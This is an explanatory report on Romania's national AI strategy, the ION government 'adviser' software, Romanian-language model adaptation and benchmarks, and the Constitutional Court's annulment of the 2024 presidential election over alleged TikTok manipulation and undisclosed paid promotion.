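# Romania's AI strategy, the ION adviser and the annulled 2024 presidential election

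## Romania's AI strategy, its institutions, ION and Romanian-language models

Romania, a European Union member of about 19 million people, elects its president directly. If no candidate wins a majority of all registered voters in the first round, the top two meet in a run-off. The president names a prime minister, whom parliament must approve. From November 2021 two old rivals, the National Liberal Party (PNL) and the Social Democratic Party (PSD), governed in coalition. The PNL's Nicolae Ciucă, a retired general, was prime minister until June 2023, when he handed over to the PSD's Marcel Ciolacu, as the parties had agreed. In March 2023 Ciucă presented ION, an AI "adviser" to the government. In July 2024 Ciolacu's government approved the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence 2024–2027, or SN-IA after its Romanian initials. Five months later the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential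 election in which Ciucă had been a candidate. The court cited, among other things, the misuse of algorithms and AI in the campaign.

### Who is responsible for what

The Ministry of Economy, Digitalisation, Entrepreneurship and Tourism is responsible for digital policy. It took over this role from the Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digitalisation, which ran the AI strategy while officials were still writing it. The current ministry has a minister delegated to digitalisation and AI. Costinel Bogdan Dumitru, an independent, took that post in October 2026, according to the national news agency Agerpres (*Costinel Bogdan Dumitru (independent), învestit ministru delegat pentru Digitalizare și Inteligență Artificială*, 2026). In late November, the prime minister, Luca Niculescu, appointed a state secretary to support Dumitru (Agerpres, *Mihaela Leila Banciu și Maria-Alexandra Chivu, numite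 secretari de stat*, 2026).

The Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania (ADR) builds and coordinates the public administration's digital systems. ANCOM regulates telecoms and checks radio equipment on the market. It is also the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms' obligations to their users. In that role, it decides, for example, which Romanian organisations become "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first.

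Who is in charge of all this is still disputed in Bucharest. Corina Vasile (2026), who directs the software industry's employers' association, wrote in *Cine răspunde pentru digitalizare?* that the governing programme parliament voted on in autumn 2026 was unusually explicit about who is responsible for digitalisation. She complained that the government's first ordinance then gave a different answer. A few days earlier, Dumitrescu (2026) had reported in *Digitalizarea administrației, coordonată de la Palatul Victoria* that coordination would move to the seat of government and that ADR would get wider powers over AI.

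The EU's AI Act adds another layer of jobs. The act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems (in hiring, say, or the courts) and requires openness about chatbots and synthetic media. Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems and can punish breaches, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems. A government memorandum, Guvernul României's *Desemnarea autorităților naționale competente și stabilirea punctului național unic de contact* (2026), proposed this division of labour:

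| Body | Proposed task under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ANCOM | General market surveillance; single point of contact |
| ADR | Notifying authority |
| National Bank and Financial Supervisory Authority | High-risk systems in financial services |
| Data protection authority | High-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics |
| Product regulators, such as the Labour Inspectorate and the medicines agency | High-risk AI in the products they already police, from machinery to medical devices |
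| National Cyber Security Directorate | Technical support on security |

These are proposals. Several of the bodies are autonomous authorities under the constitution, and the memorandum, citing the Constitutional Court's case law, concluded that only an act of parliament could give them the new powers. It also acknowledged that Romania had missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities and for notifying its penalties to the European Commission. It said that the state could not afford to set up a new body, and that ANCOM met only "some" of the conditions because AI specialists tend to go to the private sector.

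Romania was one of many member states that were late. In March 2026 the Commission's list contained single contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). When most of the act began to apply on 2 August 2026, nobody in Romania could enforce it. Bursa's *AI Act, lege europeană fără „dinţi” în România* (2026) described it in the headline as a European law without teeth. ANCOM had explained in July that neither it nor the other authorities could check or sanction anyone until the national law was in force, and that the law was still being drafted.

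The gap is smaller for elections than it looks, at least for now. The "democratic processes" in the data protection authority's portfolio are on the high-risk list in the act's third annex, and the EU has postponed the duties for that list until 2 December 2027. The rules on labelling AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December that year to mark their output.

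### The strategy: what Romania planned

The SN-IA took about three years to prepare. A team from ADR and the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca worked on a strategic framework from July 2021 to February 2023, with EU funding. Meanwhile, in September 2022, the Supreme Council of National Defence, where the president and the main ministers settle security policy, approved an inter-institutional commission to coordinate the writing of a strategy. A Romanian Committee for Artificial Intelligence followed in 2023 as an advisory body. Public consultation began in September 2023, the ministry published a draft in February 2024, and the government approved the final text on 11 July 2024.

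So the expert groundwork ended just before GPT-4 was released in March 2023. The consultations gave officials a chance to catch up, but the plan, which runs to the end of 2027, is based on a framework developed before most people had used a chatbot.

The strategy has six general objectives: to support AI education and skills, build infrastructure and reusable datasets, strengthen research, help move results from laboratories into production, encourage society to adopt AI, and establish a system of governance and regulation. *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027* (2025), an entry by Romania's national contact point in the OECD's policy database, describes the strategy as "horizontal" and covering the entire national AI ecosystem.

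A commission of representatives from 34 central public institutions, chaired by a senior ministry official, oversees the work. It monitors and "facilitates", while each institution carries out the part of the action plan in its own field. This kind of coordination depends heavily on a stable lead ministry, and the lead ministry has changed. The database entry, which the contact point updated on 28 July 2026, still lists the "Ministry for Communications and Information Society" as the body responsible for implementation, a name the government dropped years ago.

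The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a 2024 survey and interviews, lists the intended funding sources for Romania's AI strategy: regional and digitalisation programmes, the post-pandemic recovery plan, the EU's Horizon Europe research fund and the national research plan. It gives no total for the strategy, but it describes separate projects at very different stages.

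Some projects are only plans. A national action plan expects Romania to go from two "edge nodes" (small data centres close to users) in 2022 to 113 by 2030, but it has no reported funding, and officials were still preparing a working group to look for some. Others are funded programmes, such as the government cloud, which has a budget of roughly €375 million but will mostly run ordinary administrative services that have little to do with AI. Others have produced something people can already use. The national informatics institute in Bucharest, for example, opened eight innovation laboratories between 2022 and 2024, one of them for AI. These three categories are easily confused in government presentations, and adding up the budgets overstates the strategy's own funding, because most of the money comes from other programmes.

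The strategy's research objective has three specific aims, one of which is to reduce the fragmentation of Romanian AI research by bringing scattered teams into national hubs. The corresponding project is the Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence, a consortium of seven universities and eight small and medium-sized companies with €65.25 million from the EU and the state budget. It covers trustworthy AI, medicine, security and space, among other fields. Each specific aim in the strategy has impact indicators, with an intermediate target for 2025 and a final one for 2027.

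The hub started on 1 March 2025, so it had ten months to contribute to the 2025 target, and it runs until the end of 2029, two years after the strategy expires. It is unclear whether research is less fragmented than before. As of July 2026, no result for the 2025 target had been published, and when asked whether anyone had evaluated the strategy, the national contact point answered "Not yet, but an evaluation is foreseen". The consortium and its grant exist, which is more than many strategies achieve, but they are evidence of spending rather than of the effects the indicators were meant to measure.

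Romanian politicians also seem dissatisfied with the strategy. In June 2026 Eduard Mititelu, a nominee for minister, told a parliamentary hearing that it needed updating, according to Agerpres' *Parlament* (2026). Antipa's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports that President Nicușor Dan went further on 19 November, saying that the Romanian state lacked an AI strategy. This is literally wrong, since the SN-IA runs for another year, and is probably better read as a criticism of how little the strategy guides what the state does. Six days later Dumitru, the delegated minister, called for a move from strategies to a public administration that performs well and cuts bureaucracy, according to Curierul Național's *Ministrul Bogdan Dumitru, la conferința Grupului Băncii Mondiale* (2026).

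### ION, the "adviser"

ION came before the strategy and got far more attention. On 1 March 2023 Ciucă presented it at a government meeting as a new honorary adviser, the first of its kind in the world. The ministers saw a tall, mirror-like panel that greeted the prime minister in a synthetic voice. Humans.ai, a Bucharest company, developed the software with Romanian AI researchers and computer science professors. Nicu Sebe, a Romanian professor at the University of Trento in Italy, coordinated the researchers.

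ION was meant to tell the government, in near real time, what Romanians were worried about. *ION* (2025), an entry in the same OECD database, describes three sources of input. People could write to ION through the online portal ion.gov.ro or leave a message in person at the mirror. The software would also scan social media for public concerns, so people could contribute without having heard of it.

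The software was then to identify the main topics and measure sentiment, so that officials would get a quick overview instead of a pile of messages. The entry gives no technical detail beyond mentioning natural-language processing and computer vision, but programs that analyze text this way usually turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They group messages whose numbers are close together, so that "the hospital has no doctors" and "I waited nine hours in A&E" end up in the same group. A second model scores each message as positive, negative or neutral. Officials would then receive a ranking of topics, showing, for example, that messages about health care have increased this week and are mostly negative.

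ION could fairly be described as an opinion monitor with a persona. An adviser ordinarily examines a problem and recommends something, and others can later judge whether the recommendation was any good. Nothing in the description of ION involves weighing options or proposing a policy, so the title of adviser suggested a kind of judgement that the system was not designed to exercise. Marketing departments have bought similar tools for years under the name "social listening". ION could still have been useful, since ministries do learn about problems late, and the developers' stated aim of shortening the delay was sensible.

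As an opinion monitor, ION faced a sampling problem. People who post about politics are not a random sample of the population, and an older villager without a Facebook account is not counted. Polling companies correct for this with data on age, sex and region. Software that analyses public posts usually lacks this data about the people who wrote them, or has only estimates.

It also counts posts rather than people. If 5,000 messages complain about the same motorway, they may come from 5,000 drivers or from fifty accounts that each posted a hundred times. The topic ranking would be the same unless someone first filtered out coordinated accounts, so it would have been easy to push an issue in front of the prime minister. In late 2024, Romanians argued about the same weakness in TikTok's ranking of videos.

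The privacy question is less clear. Political opinions are among the categories of information that EU data protection law protects most strictly, though the law makes an exception for sensitive information that people have "manifestly" published themselves. Even so, someone who complains to friends online about the health minister has not obviously agreed to let the government use the complaint. The seriousness of the concern depended on details such as whether the system stored names or only totals.

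Ciucă left office in June 2023, less than four months after the launch, and it is hard to establish what happened to ION after that. Romania's contact point added it to the OECD database in September 2025 with the status "Active". The entry lists Humans.ai as the responsible organisation and leaves the field for participating organisations empty, which is odd for something that a prime minister had introduced as a member of the team. There are no figures on users or messages, no example of a report that reached a minister, and no evaluation. No decision is known to have rested on ION's output. "Active" may mean that the company still maintains the software, or simply that nobody has changed the field, so it is very weak evidence that ION is a working public service.

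### Models that came with tests

ION's developers could have tested at least part of their system in public. In 2021, researchers at the University of Bucharest released LaRoSeDa, a set of 15,000 Romanian product reviews labelled positive or negative, to test how well software detects sentiment in Romanian. Product reviews differ from political posts, but a score on LaRoSeDa would have given some initial evidence of how well ION detected sentiment.

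Romanian research on language technology is much older than the current excitement. The Romanian Academy's Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after the engineer Mihai Drăgănescu, dates from 1994. It works on natural-language processing and machine learning, and helped to build CoRoLa, a large reference corpus of contemporary Romanian. Politehnica University in Bucharest has an international centre of excellence in AI. The Technical University of Cluj-Napoca is building an institute of its own for about €21 million, which held a first symposium in October 2024. (The OECD's table of projects has it under the Academy institute's name, so the two are easy to confuse.)

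The best-documented Romanian work on chatbots is OpenLLM-Ro, a project with researchers from Politehnica, the University of Bucharest and the Institute for Logic and Data Science. The team's starting point is that language models are trained on very little Romanian. About 90% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2, an open model from 2023, was English, and 0.03% was Romanian. The model could write in Romanian, but not very well, and it often switched to English.

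Training a large model from scratch costs far more than a university can spend, so the team adapts existing ones. Masala and colleagues described the method in 2024 in *Vorbești Românește?* ("Do you speak Romanian?"). For Llama 2, the researchers first continued its training, using Romanian web pages. Many millions of times, the model predicts the next word fragment from the text before it and is adjusted slightly towards the right answer. Mathematically, training lowers the sum of −log p(next fragment | the text before it), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. This training improves the model's Romanian but does not teach it to follow requests.

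The team needed examples of instructions with good answers, and hardly any existed in Romanian, so it machine-translated English collections. As a result, the model learns to answer in Romanian about things that English speakers tend to ask, along with any mistakes the translation introduced. With later, stronger open models, the team skipped the extra training on web text and went straight to the translated instructions.

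Most of the benchmarks used to test the models are Romanian translations of well-known English ones, including school science questions, general exam questions and arithmetic word problems. The researchers added tests originally in Romanian, including LaRoSeDa and a new set of questions about Romanian culture, because a model can do well on a translated American exam and still fail questions about Romania. The scores below come from the project's own model cards. The average covers six translated benchmarks, and higher scores are better.

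| Model | Average | Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (original) | 36.84 | 4.90 | 44.09 |
| RoLlama2 7B Instruct (May 2024) | 45.71 | 18.78 | 44.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (original) | 49.87 | 35.56 | 50.54 |
| RoLlama3.1 8B Instruct (October 2024) | 53.03 | 44.30 | 45.82 |

The first adaptation, of Llama 2, gained almost nine points on average. The second, of Llama 3.1, gained about three, and it lost nearly five points on the test of common falsehoods. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on much more text, in more languages, so the Romanian team had less to improve. The original Llama 3.1 also comfortably beat the adapted Llama 2. A sceptic could conclude that waiting for the next foreign model is the cheapest AI policy for Romania. But the adapted Llama 3.1 still beat the original on most of these tests, and anyone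 can download it and run it on their own machines, which is useful for confidential text such as tax files.

These results are from 2024 and cover only small models, so they don't represent the state of the art. OpenLLM-Ro released updated versions in April 2025. Earlier that year, another group at Politehnica took the harder approach of training a small model, LLMic, from scratch on Romanian and English. Bădoiu and colleagues reported in *LLMic* (2025) that, after further training for translation, the model translated English into Romanian better than existing systems.

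Dumitru, the delegated minister, argued in Income Magazine's *Ministrul pentru Digitalizare consideră că statul ar trebui să internalizeze modele AI* that a Romanian frontier model, one that could compete with the world's best, would not be feasible. The minister instead favoured bringing existing models in-house and adapting them, including open-source ones.

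## What "algorithmic manipulation" meant in Georgescu's TikTok campaign

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist independent, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi of the centre-right Save Romania Union came second with about 19.2% and qualified for the run-off. Ciolacu, the sitting prime minister, finished fewer than 3,000 votes behind Lasconi. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, took 13.9%. Ciucă, who had presented ION the year before, got 8.8%. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero lei.

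Georgescu rose quickly in the polls in November 2024, although accounts of the upset often put him at about 5%. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) lists polls that put him below 1% at the start of the month, at 6.2% in the middle and at 10.6% on 20–21 November. Pollsters saw the rise, but even their last figure was less than half of his eventual share of the vote.

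That note is one of the documents that President Klaus Iohannis made public on 4 December at the request of the institutions that wrote them, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT* (2024). Two are from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), the domestic agency, one is from the interior ministry, and one is an extract from a longer analysis by the Foreign Intelligence Service (SIE). Each is a few pages long. The Constitutional Court relied on them to annul the election on 6 December.

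"Algorithmic manipulation" has become the usual term for what is alleged about Georgescu's TikTok campaign. It covers at least five claims, and people regularly use evidence for one of them to argue for another.

| Claim | What it means | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Software or hidden operators run accounts that pose as ordinary, unconnected users | Shared devices, logins or payments behind the accounts |
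| Undisclosed political advertising | Someone pays for campaign content without the label or sponsor the law requires | A payment record and an unlabelled post |
| Amplification by the recommender system | TikTok's software shows one candidate more than comparable rivals | TikTok's own logs, or controlled tests with new accounts |
| AI content or AI targeting | AI produces the material, or chooses who gets which message | The files, or records of how the campaign picked its audience |
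| Russian direction | The Russian state, or someone acting for it, orders, pays for or runs the campaign | Money, messages or infrastructure leading back to Russia |

### The 25,000 accounts

The best-known figure from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) is its count of 25,000 TikTok accounts in a network that became very active on 11 November, two weeks before the vote. The SRI said 797 of the accounts dated back to 2016 and had done almost nothing until then. It found no shared internet addresses and took this as a sign that the organisers were hiding the network.

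The 25,000 accounts may have belonged to a hidden network, but their separate addresses don't establish this, because 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have had separate addresses. The note doesn't list the accounts or explain how analysts decided which ones belonged to the network.

A TikTok account can date from 2016 because TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018 and took over its users. This weakens the objection in Brussels Signal's opinion article *Zero evidence* (2025), which mocked the 797 accounts for being older than TikTok.

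The evidence for coordination on Telegram, the messaging app, is much better. A channel called @propagatorcg, created in June 2024, gave subscribers videos to distribute, hashtags to use and emoji to put next to the candidate's name. It also explained how to screen-record and alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later.

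DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) independently supports this part of the story. The lab's researchers found spikes in engagement in discussion of the election on Telegram and TikTok before the vote. They described Telegram as an unofficial command hub with close links to the campaign. Their study measures activity and coordination, but it can't show whether the people following the instructions were impostors, because many ordinary campaigns also tell volunteers what to post.

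TikTok looked at some of the same accounts and mostly found volunteers. It told Romanian officials on 28 November that 1,183 accounts had put the hashtag #CG11 on every video they posted. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, while TikTok linked most of the others to real people posting by choice. Another 83 accounts used the recommended emoji and left 2,912 comments, 23% of which came from Georgescu's official account. The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) passed on TikTok's view that these were basically "coordinated volunteers" in its *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). The growth was not organic, but there were no bot farms on the platform or technical traces connecting the devices.

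TikTok's public account changed a good deal over the following months. In a letter of 27 November, TikTok (2024) denied having found any covert influence operation around the presidential election in the previous weeks, or any foreign influence. Two days later it took down two small networks. One supported Georgescu and had 1,781 followers, as a TikTok executive told members of the European Parliament, according to The Independent. TikTok eventually counted six covert networks aimed specifically at Romania in 2024, plus some accounts it linked to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, according to Stiripesurse's *TikTok report on Romania's presidential election*. Not all six have published details that are easy to match up, but these are the main removals and disclosures:

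| When | What TikTok described | Size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A network aimed at Romanians, with no role in Georgescu's rise | Not stated in TikTok's letter |
| 29 November 2024 | A network promoting Georgescu, operating from Romania | 1,781 followers |
| November 2024 | Accounts believed to be associated with Sputnik, aimed at Romania and Moldova | 11 accounts |
| December 2024 | Inauthentic accounts aimed at Romanians | 4,453 accounts |
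| December 2024 | A network using a seller of fake engagement, posting comments for AUR and Georgescu | 27,217 accounts |

The 4,453 accounts appear in TikTok (2024), a running log of the company's election measures. TikTok disclosed the largest network in a 2025 report, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That network is about as big as the one the SRI described.

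The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II*, published by Republican staff in February 2026, includes extracts from TikTok's confidential answers to the European Commission. On 7 December 2024, TikTok wrote that it had neither found nor been shown any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. On 13 December, it reported three covert operations during the election period, none of them from Russia. These answers are evidence of what TikTok knew in the first half of December, but they don't establish what it found later, so they don't prove that the network never existed, as some people who cite TikTok claim.

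The SRI may still have been wrong, because the similar totals may be a coincidence and the network that TikTok dated to December may have operated mostly after the first round. In its *Information Note*, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs reported that it had identified no "actual artificial amplification campaign" on TikTok up to 24 November, and that views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November.

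TikTok's routine removals are also weak evidence about Georgescu's campaign. Between September and November, TikTok removed more than 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers, but it did not link these totals to any candidate. It also removed more than 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu and more than 650 impersonating other candidates.

Fake accounts promoted Georgescu, and someone apparently used a commercial supplier to do it. No one has proved that the 25,000 accounts the SRI reported were fake, or that they did much before people voted.

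### Who paid the influencers

The evidence of undisclosed advertising is the strongest of the five. TikTok confirmed to the Romanian authorities that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian with a background in cryptocurrency firms, had used the account "bogpr" between 24 October and 24 November to pay $381,000 to users involved in promoting Georgescu. The Romanian Intelligence Service put Peșchir's total donations on TikTok at more than a million euros, without saying over what period or how much of it concerned the election. It also reported that a South African company, FA Agency, had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video.

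Someone can give money to a candidate's supporter without paying for that support. TikTok viewers send gifts of money during livestreams for many reasons, and Peșchir was well known for sending them. Police nevertheless arrested him in March 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters by electronic means, according to BBC's *The TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal*. VSquare described the formal accusation as vote buying. A court would have to decide what the money was for, but payments on this scale are hard to reconcile with a campaign that officially cost nothing.

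Officials also found that none of Georgescu's own posts carried the code identifying the campaign's financial agent, which Romanian election material must have. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of material without the code. TikTok received the request on the morning of the 21st and confirmed almost thirty hours later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The SRI wrote that some were still visible there on election day.

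A second set of payments went through FameUp, an online marketplace where companies hire small influencers. The interior ministry found about 130 TikTok accounts using three hashtags, which translate as "balance and verticality" (roughly, integrity), "presidential elections 2024" and "the right leader for me". Influencers received about 400 lei, or €80, for every 20,000 followers. Most did not label the videos as paid.

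In the campaign, influencers read from a script about the qualities a good president should have, without naming anyone. Commenters under the videos then supplied a name, usually Călin Georgescu's. The ministry noticed odd wording in these comments and suspected that some came from fake accounts. It also believed that most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. When the ministry wrote its note, only 51 influencers still had their videos up with the three hashtags.

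In December 2024 the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that Ciucă's own party, the PNL, had paid for the campaign. Snoop relied on a confidential source familiar with an inquiry by the tax authority. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) summarised Snoop's findings, including that an agency called Kensington Communication had picked some 130 influencers to talk about the qualities of a future president.

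Neither the PNL nor the agency, Kensington, denied that there had been a campaign. The PNL said someone had hijacked it to support Georgescu. Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. It said its hashtag had been "balance and sincerity" and that somebody had changed it on FameUp without the agency's involvement, according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*.

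There are at least two possible explanations. Someone may have deliberately diverted the campaign, which would require access to the brief on FameUp. Or Georgescu's supporters may have noticed many popular videos about an unnamed ideal president and supplied his name. The changed hashtag fits the first explanation better, but it doesn't show who changed it. A party that pays for advertising without naming its candidate also runs an obvious risk of helping a rival.

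The House Judiciary Committee's staff went too far in the other direction when they wrote that the alleged Russian campaign "had, in fact, been funded by another Romanian political party". Snoop's finding covers the FameUp videos but doesn't explain Peșchir's payments, the Telegram channel or the accounts bought from a seller of fake engagement.

### What the recommender system did

TikTok's main feed, "For You", shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. In broad terms, the recommender system predicts how each user will react to a video from signals such as whether others watched it to the end, commented on it or shared it. A video that does well with a small audience is shown to a larger one. Early comments therefore matter a great deal, which is why the instructions on Telegram were so specific about hashtags and emoji.

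A candidate can become very visible in this way without anyone tampering with the software. Users may enjoy the videos, organised supporters or fake accounts may supply the early engagement, or TikTok may apply its rules to some candidates and not to others. All three would produce the same feed, but only the last is clearly something TikTok did.

The SRI accused TikTok of treating candidates unequally. It argued that because Georgescu's posts carried no candidate label, TikTok handled posts from the network as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while it "massively filtered" posts by rivals. This is plausible, but the notes contain no view counts for the other candidates, so they don't show how large the advantage was. According to the interior ministry, Georgescu's hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's global trends between 13 and 26 November, a period that includes two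 days after the vote.

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested how much TikTok's "For You" feed exposed users to each of the two run-off candidates. The feed significantly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, which also described it as an open question how far malign actors, rather than ordinary user behaviour, had caused the gap. The test took place after the first round on 24 November, when Georgescu was already the biggest story in the country, with nearly two million Google searches for his name on election night alone, so it is weak evidence of a large gap before that date.

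Global Witness ran another test before the 2025 rerun. *Inquiry on DSA enforcement* (Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu, 2025), a question to the Commission from two members of the European Parliament, cited the test as showing that TikTok disproportionately promoted far-right content to users who had started with balanced interests. That makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke, but the new test covered a different election with different candidates.

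The amplification may also have extended beyond the feed to TikTok's search suggestions, where people looking for something to watch would have seen Georgescu's name, according to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), an academic case study. The recommender system very likely helped Georgescu, since that is how anything spreads on TikTok, but nobody outside the company has shown how much of that help was due to manipulation.

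### Artificial intelligence in the narrow sense

A recommender system is a form of AI, so in that sense AI was involved from the beginning. Many people take "algorithmic manipulation" to mean something else, such as deepfakes or software that writes a different message for each voter.

The declassified notes contain very little about the use of AI in Georgescu's campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes Russia using AI to produce content quickly, create deepfakes to discredit inconvenient candidates, and potentially adapt propaganda to individuals in real time. The extract covers Russian methods and intentions in general and doesn't mention Georgescu. The SRI and the interior ministry described people following instructions and reading scripts, and they identified no AI-generated video in his campaign. These documents don't support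 the claim that the campaign used AI, though it could still be true, since a supporter using a chatbot leaves few traces.

### The case for a Russian hand

The SIE's extract explains why Russia would have wanted to interfere. The service wrote that Moscow sees Romania as an enemy and has a growing interest in supporting Eurosceptic candidates there. This is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that Russia ran this campaign.

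The SRI's second note describes the activity of the accounts as "allegedly coordinated by a state actor", but doesn't name the state or explain the basis for the allegation. The note also discusses at length a separate issue, more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems from computers in over 33 countries. Login details for Romanian election websites had also appeared on cybercrime platforms of Russian origin. The SRI judged that the scale and methods of the attacks pointed to a state-sponsored attacker, but acknowledged that it had no clear data on who was responsible or whether the attacks affected the election.

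The interior ministry compared the influencer campaign with "Brother next to Brother", an operation in Ukraine before the invasion that it attributed to Russia, and called the two "identical". In both cases, organisers hired small influencers, prescribed hashtags and emoji, and paid small fees, $17 a video in Ukraine. But the PNL turned out to have paid for the Romanian campaign. The similarities are also what one would expect of influencer marketing in general, where a client sends a brief and a price list. To support the analogy, the ministry needed evidence that Russians took over the PNL's campaign, and it offered none.

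TikTok itself had a small Russian connection through 11 accounts linked to Sputnik, although the published descriptions don't say that these accounts promoted Georgescu. When TikTok wrote "none from Russia", it was describing three covert networks, not all activity on the platform. The company also can't see bank transfers or private Telegram chats, and it was defending its own conduct when it answered the Commission. Dumitrescu reports in *US House of Representatives* that President Nicușor Dan made a related point in response to the House report, saying Russia's meddling "was not limited to a single social media platform".

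Russia has denied any interference, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WABX. In mid-December 2024 the SIE was still the only Romanian institution to have explicitly named Russia, according to Romania Insider's *Russia launched cyberattacks against Romania trying to influence electoral process*. VSquare reported that by May 2025 no one had been able to prove the Russian influence the SRI had alluded to. When prosecutors indicted Georgescu that September, the prosecutor general publicly described a Russian hybrid operation against Romania, including online. An indictment is one side's case, but it adds to the thin notes the Romanian state put forward in December 2024. Those notes alone make it reasonable to suspect that Russia directed the TikTok campaign, but they don't prove it.

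### Did it change the result?

The SRI wrote that the coordinated campaign for Georgescu "managed to ensure his victory". Its evidence is that TikTok activity rose first, then his poll numbers rose, and then he won. The same sequence would appear if a candidate became popular for other reasons and supporters went online to say so.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. For the manipulation to have put him in the runoff, it must have won him more votes than that, or somewhat fewer if some of those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu or Lasconi. We can't tell from the known reach figures whether it did. The ministry credited the hired influencers with about 8 million active followers, but TikTok had only about 8 million users in Romania, so many of those followers must have been counted more than once or lived abroad. Individual videos got between 1,000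 and 500,000 views, but we don't know how many of those views led to votes for Georgescu.

The studies described here measured engagement, coordination or exposure, not votes. Measuring the effect on votes would take, for example, a survey that followed the same voters through the campaign and matched their answers to what TikTok had shown them. Researchers would still have to account for people who already liked Georgescu watching more of him.

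The data needed to study what happened on TikTok existed and may still exist. In *Elections* (2025), the Romanian think tank Expert Forum asked why thorough research was still impossible and how researchers might use the data that the European Commission had ordered TikTok to preserve.

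## The annulment, Georgescu's exclusion and the 2025 rerun

The Constitutional Court decided what to do about the first round within two weeks, long before anyone could have done that research. Article 52 of the presidential election law allows parties and candidates to ask the Court to annul an election for fraud. In 2024 the deadline was midnight on 26 November, two days after the vote. On 28 November the judges rejected one losing candidate's request for missing the deadline. The same day they took up a complaint from another, Cristian Terheș, who alleged fraud in the votes for Lasconi. They unanimously ordered a recount of all ballots, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024).

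The Supreme Council of National Defence also met on 28 November. It announced that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure and preferential treatment. It did not name the candidate, but the media easily identified him as Georgescu. On 2 December, after a partial recount, the Court rejected Terheș's complaint and confirmed the first-round result in Ruling 31. Iohannis declassified the notes on 4 December, and new requests for annulment followed. On the evening of 5 December, the Court announced that it would examine the requests after the run-off scheduled for 8 December. The next day, when Romanians abroad had already started voting, the nine judges met on their own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election in Ruling 32.

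Georgescu and AUR called the annulment a judicial coup. Lasconi, Georgescu's opponent in the run-off, also called it illegal and a "trampling of democracy", according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed the run-off, said it was the only correct solution.

### The Court's argument

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr. 32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) is only ten pages long. The judges never named Georgescu, TikTok or Russia in it. They wrote of "one of the candidates" and "social media platforms", and warned in general terms against interference by state or non-state entities. Their argument has four premises:

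1. Article 146(f) of the constitution allows the Court to act on its own motion.
2. The declassified notes are sufficient proof of what happened.
3. Unlabelled promotion, undeclared money and misused algorithms made the vote unfree and the contest unequal.
4. Only a complete rerun could put this right.

The most useful standards for judging these premises come from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The president of the Council's parliamentary assembly asked it when a constitutional court may invalidate elections, "drawing from the recent Romanian case". The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) answers in general terms and expressly declines to go into the Romanian facts or examine the ruling. The Commission therefore neither approved nor condemned the annulment, and applying its standards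 to Ruling 32 goes further than the Commission did.

### Acting without a complaint

Article 146(f) requires the Court to ensure that the procedure for electing the president is respected and to confirm the results. The judges wrote that this power cannot be read narrowly, because the Court guards the supremacy of the constitution.

Article 52 of the election law is much narrower. Only electoral competitors can apply for an annulment, they have to meet a deadline, and the fraud must have affected who won or who qualified for the run-off. The judges had enforced that deadline against a candidate eight days before Ruling 32, but in Ruling 32 they didn't mention Article 52, as the Commission pointed out in a footnote. If the Court can start a case itself whenever it likes, the deadline serves little purpose.

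In the Court's defence, the constitution ranks above the election law, and a duty to protect the procedure would mean little if the judges had to ignore serious fraud discovered after the deadline. The Commission replied that dissatisfied candidates and parties can normally be expected to complain. In Romania they did complain, but the important evidence became public only after the deadline. The Commission found no clear international standard on annulment after a deadline and accepted that new evidence could justify reopening a confirmed result.

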